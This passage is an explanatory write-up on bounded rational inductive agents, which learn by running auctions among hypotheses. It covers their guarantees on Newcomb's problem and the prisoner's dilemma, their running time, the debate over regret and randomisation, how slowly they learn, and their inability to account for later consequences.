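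- **Pseudorandom payoffs:** suppose the option's payoffs are instead pseudorandom, with averages that a fast program can calculate. In the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those averages.

The second theorem also holds for truly random payoffs such as coin tosses. It holds for pseudorandom payoffs only if programs that run as long as the agent cannot predict them, because the agent decides when to run its tests. An agent that could predict the digits of π might test the digit hypothesis only when the digit was 0.

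The first theorem also covers Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is always right, taking only the closed box pays $1 million, so a BRIA that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take only the closed box, which is also the right choice under evidential decision theory.

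### Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

When two BRIAs play the same game repeatedly, each must average, in the long run, at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection pays $1 each, that guaranteed amount is $1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amount is possible for some pair of BRIAs. For example, two BRIAs can cooperate nearly all the time.

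For example, two agents could always estimate $2 and both cooperate in a random 97% of rounds. In each remaining round, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises it more than $2, while the other defects. A hypothesis can earn at most $1 against a defector, so its record falls by more than $1 per test. Each agent averages at least 0.97 × $3 = $2.91, so neither overestimates, and both are BRIAs.

A BRIA judges each choice only by its immediate reward, so the threat of later punishment can't explain its cooperation, as it usually does in theorems about repeated games. The theorem also proves only that cooperating pairs of BRIAs exist. The example uses two agents designed as a pair so that each defects when the other runs a test. It doesn't follow that agents designed separately would learn to cooperate.

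In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes a case that needs no such arrangement. Two exact copies of an auction agent always make the same choice, so cooperating pays $3 and defecting pays $1. Hypotheses that promise the $4 a lone defector would get lose money, and the copies learn to cooperate. Cooperation can break down if the hypotheses make the two agents act differently, for instance by basing their recommendations on a detail that only one agent can see. In Oesterheld's experiments, with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He said he was unsure whether cooperation could arise without carefully matching the two auctions.

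### How much time the agent needs

The auction takes little more time than running the hypotheses, since the agent only has to compare their bids and update their balances. It needs nothing like the search for stable prices that makes the logical induction algorithm so slow. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every hypothesis takes time at most proportional to g(t) in round t, a BRIA can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q is any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly.

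The factor q is needed because the agent has to consider more and more hypotheses. It could add one in round 10, another in round 100, another in round 1,000 and so on, and would then have only six to run in round one million. But it wouldn't try the hundredth hypothesis until round 10¹⁰⁰.

Another diagonal argument shows that a BRIA cannot be as fast as its hypotheses if it keeps facing rounds in which it has at least two options and its estimate is below 1. If it were as fast, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in each of these rounds, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. This hypothesis would keep promising more than the agent estimates, but the agent would never test it, because the agent would never take the recommended option.

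### Regret, and whether a rational agent must randomise

Computer scientists usually judge agents like these by their regret. Suppose several experts each recommend an option in every round. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always following the best expert, assuming every option's reward would have stayed the same. The usual goal is for average regret per round to approach 0.

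In the Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can keep its average regret below ¼. If it always takes a₀, it earns ½ per round, but by the rules of the offer a₁ would have paid 1. If it alternates, it earns ¼ per round, and either option alone would have averaged ½. An agent can bring its average regret down to 0 by choosing with coin tosses that the environment can't predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues grant that software nearly always has such coins available, because an opponent would need to know the machine's exact state as well as its code to predict them. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on this. They also argue that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their example, the agent takes option a₁ with probability p, and the environment sets the payoffs accordingly:

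- a₁ pays ¼ + p/2
- a₂ pays p/4 more than a₁

An agent that always takes a₁ earns ¾ a round, and one that always takes a₂ earns ¼. But the agent that takes a₁ has an average regret of ¼, because a₂ would have earned it 1, while the agent that takes a₂ has no regret. An agent that minimises regret therefore learns to take a₂.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and decision theorists disagree about what is rational there. A defender of regret could reply that a₂ gives a higher reward in every round. A second version, in which both actions give the same reward in any given round, is harder to answer. Every agent then has zero regret, but always taking a₁ still yields three times as much reward as always taking a₂. So low regret doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned to act well when its environment responds to how it chooses.

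Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against what the true incomplete hypothesis guarantees, so regret doesn't depend on what untaken options would have given. In the Adversarial Offer, this hypothesis could be that a₀ gives a reward of ½ and a₁ gives anything from 0 to 1. The best guaranteed reward is then ½, so an agent that always takes a₀ has no regret and doesn't need to randomise.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working agent of this worst-case kind for simple one-step problems. They report that it chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Their agent starts with a model of the type of environment it is in, whereas a BRIA learns from its rewards alone.

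### How long the learning takes

The theorems on BRIAs concern only long-run averages, and a good hypothesis can take extremely long to win its first auction. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, the thousandth hypothesis receives a millionth of what the first one does. Suppose the thousandth hypothesis could earn the agent 0.9 a round, and the best hypothesis so far bids 0.5. The thousandth has to accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, and it won't have that much until a round whose number has more than 217,000 digits. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but also give more money to bad hypotheses.

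Testing can also do harm. A logical inductor can test a new trader with almost no risk, because a trader with very little money hardly affects the prices. But an agent can test advice about what to do only by following it. Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that an agent will occasionally make a disastrous decision if one of its hypotheses recommends it. The theory assumes there will always be another round, so it has no special protection against fatal mistakes.

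For the same reason, a BRIA's choices never settle completely. If it had to name a fair price for a bet on a coin toss every day, it would almost always be right but would keep returning to absurd prices, though less and less often.

### Choices with later consequences

A BRIA ignores the effects of its choices on later rounds. If taking a blue box gave a reward of 1 today but reduced every reward for the next 1,000 days, the BRIA would still learn to take the box. It also fails Garrabrant's secret-bit problem, because on a 0-day a hypothesis can recommend the $10, promise a reward of $10 and always be right.

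In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests having hypotheses bid on the total of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. He hadn't worked this out in detail, and he noted that a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan can't safely bid what the plan is worth, because a foolish hypothesis might outbid it halfway through.

Selling whole plans in advance doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a plan pays 15 or 5, depending on a fair coin tossed after the sale. It is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis would bid up to 10. If others may buy the plan from it by offering slightly more than it paid, one of them can wait for the toss and buy only when the plan will pay 15. The original buyer then gets about 10 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 7.5. It can no longer afford to bid 10, so the agent may choose a plan worth 8 instead. But if owners can refuse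 to sell, a hypothesis that gets rich early can hold on to plans that others would carry out better.

### A single decision

Under bounded optimality, the designer must find the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues provide a general method for building BRIAs, but they give up any guarantee about a particular round. They say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

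If later rewards don't depend on earlier choices, we can change a BRIA's first million choices however we like and it will still be a BRIA. A program that has one minute to choose between $40 and a single ticket can therefore take either without violating the theory.
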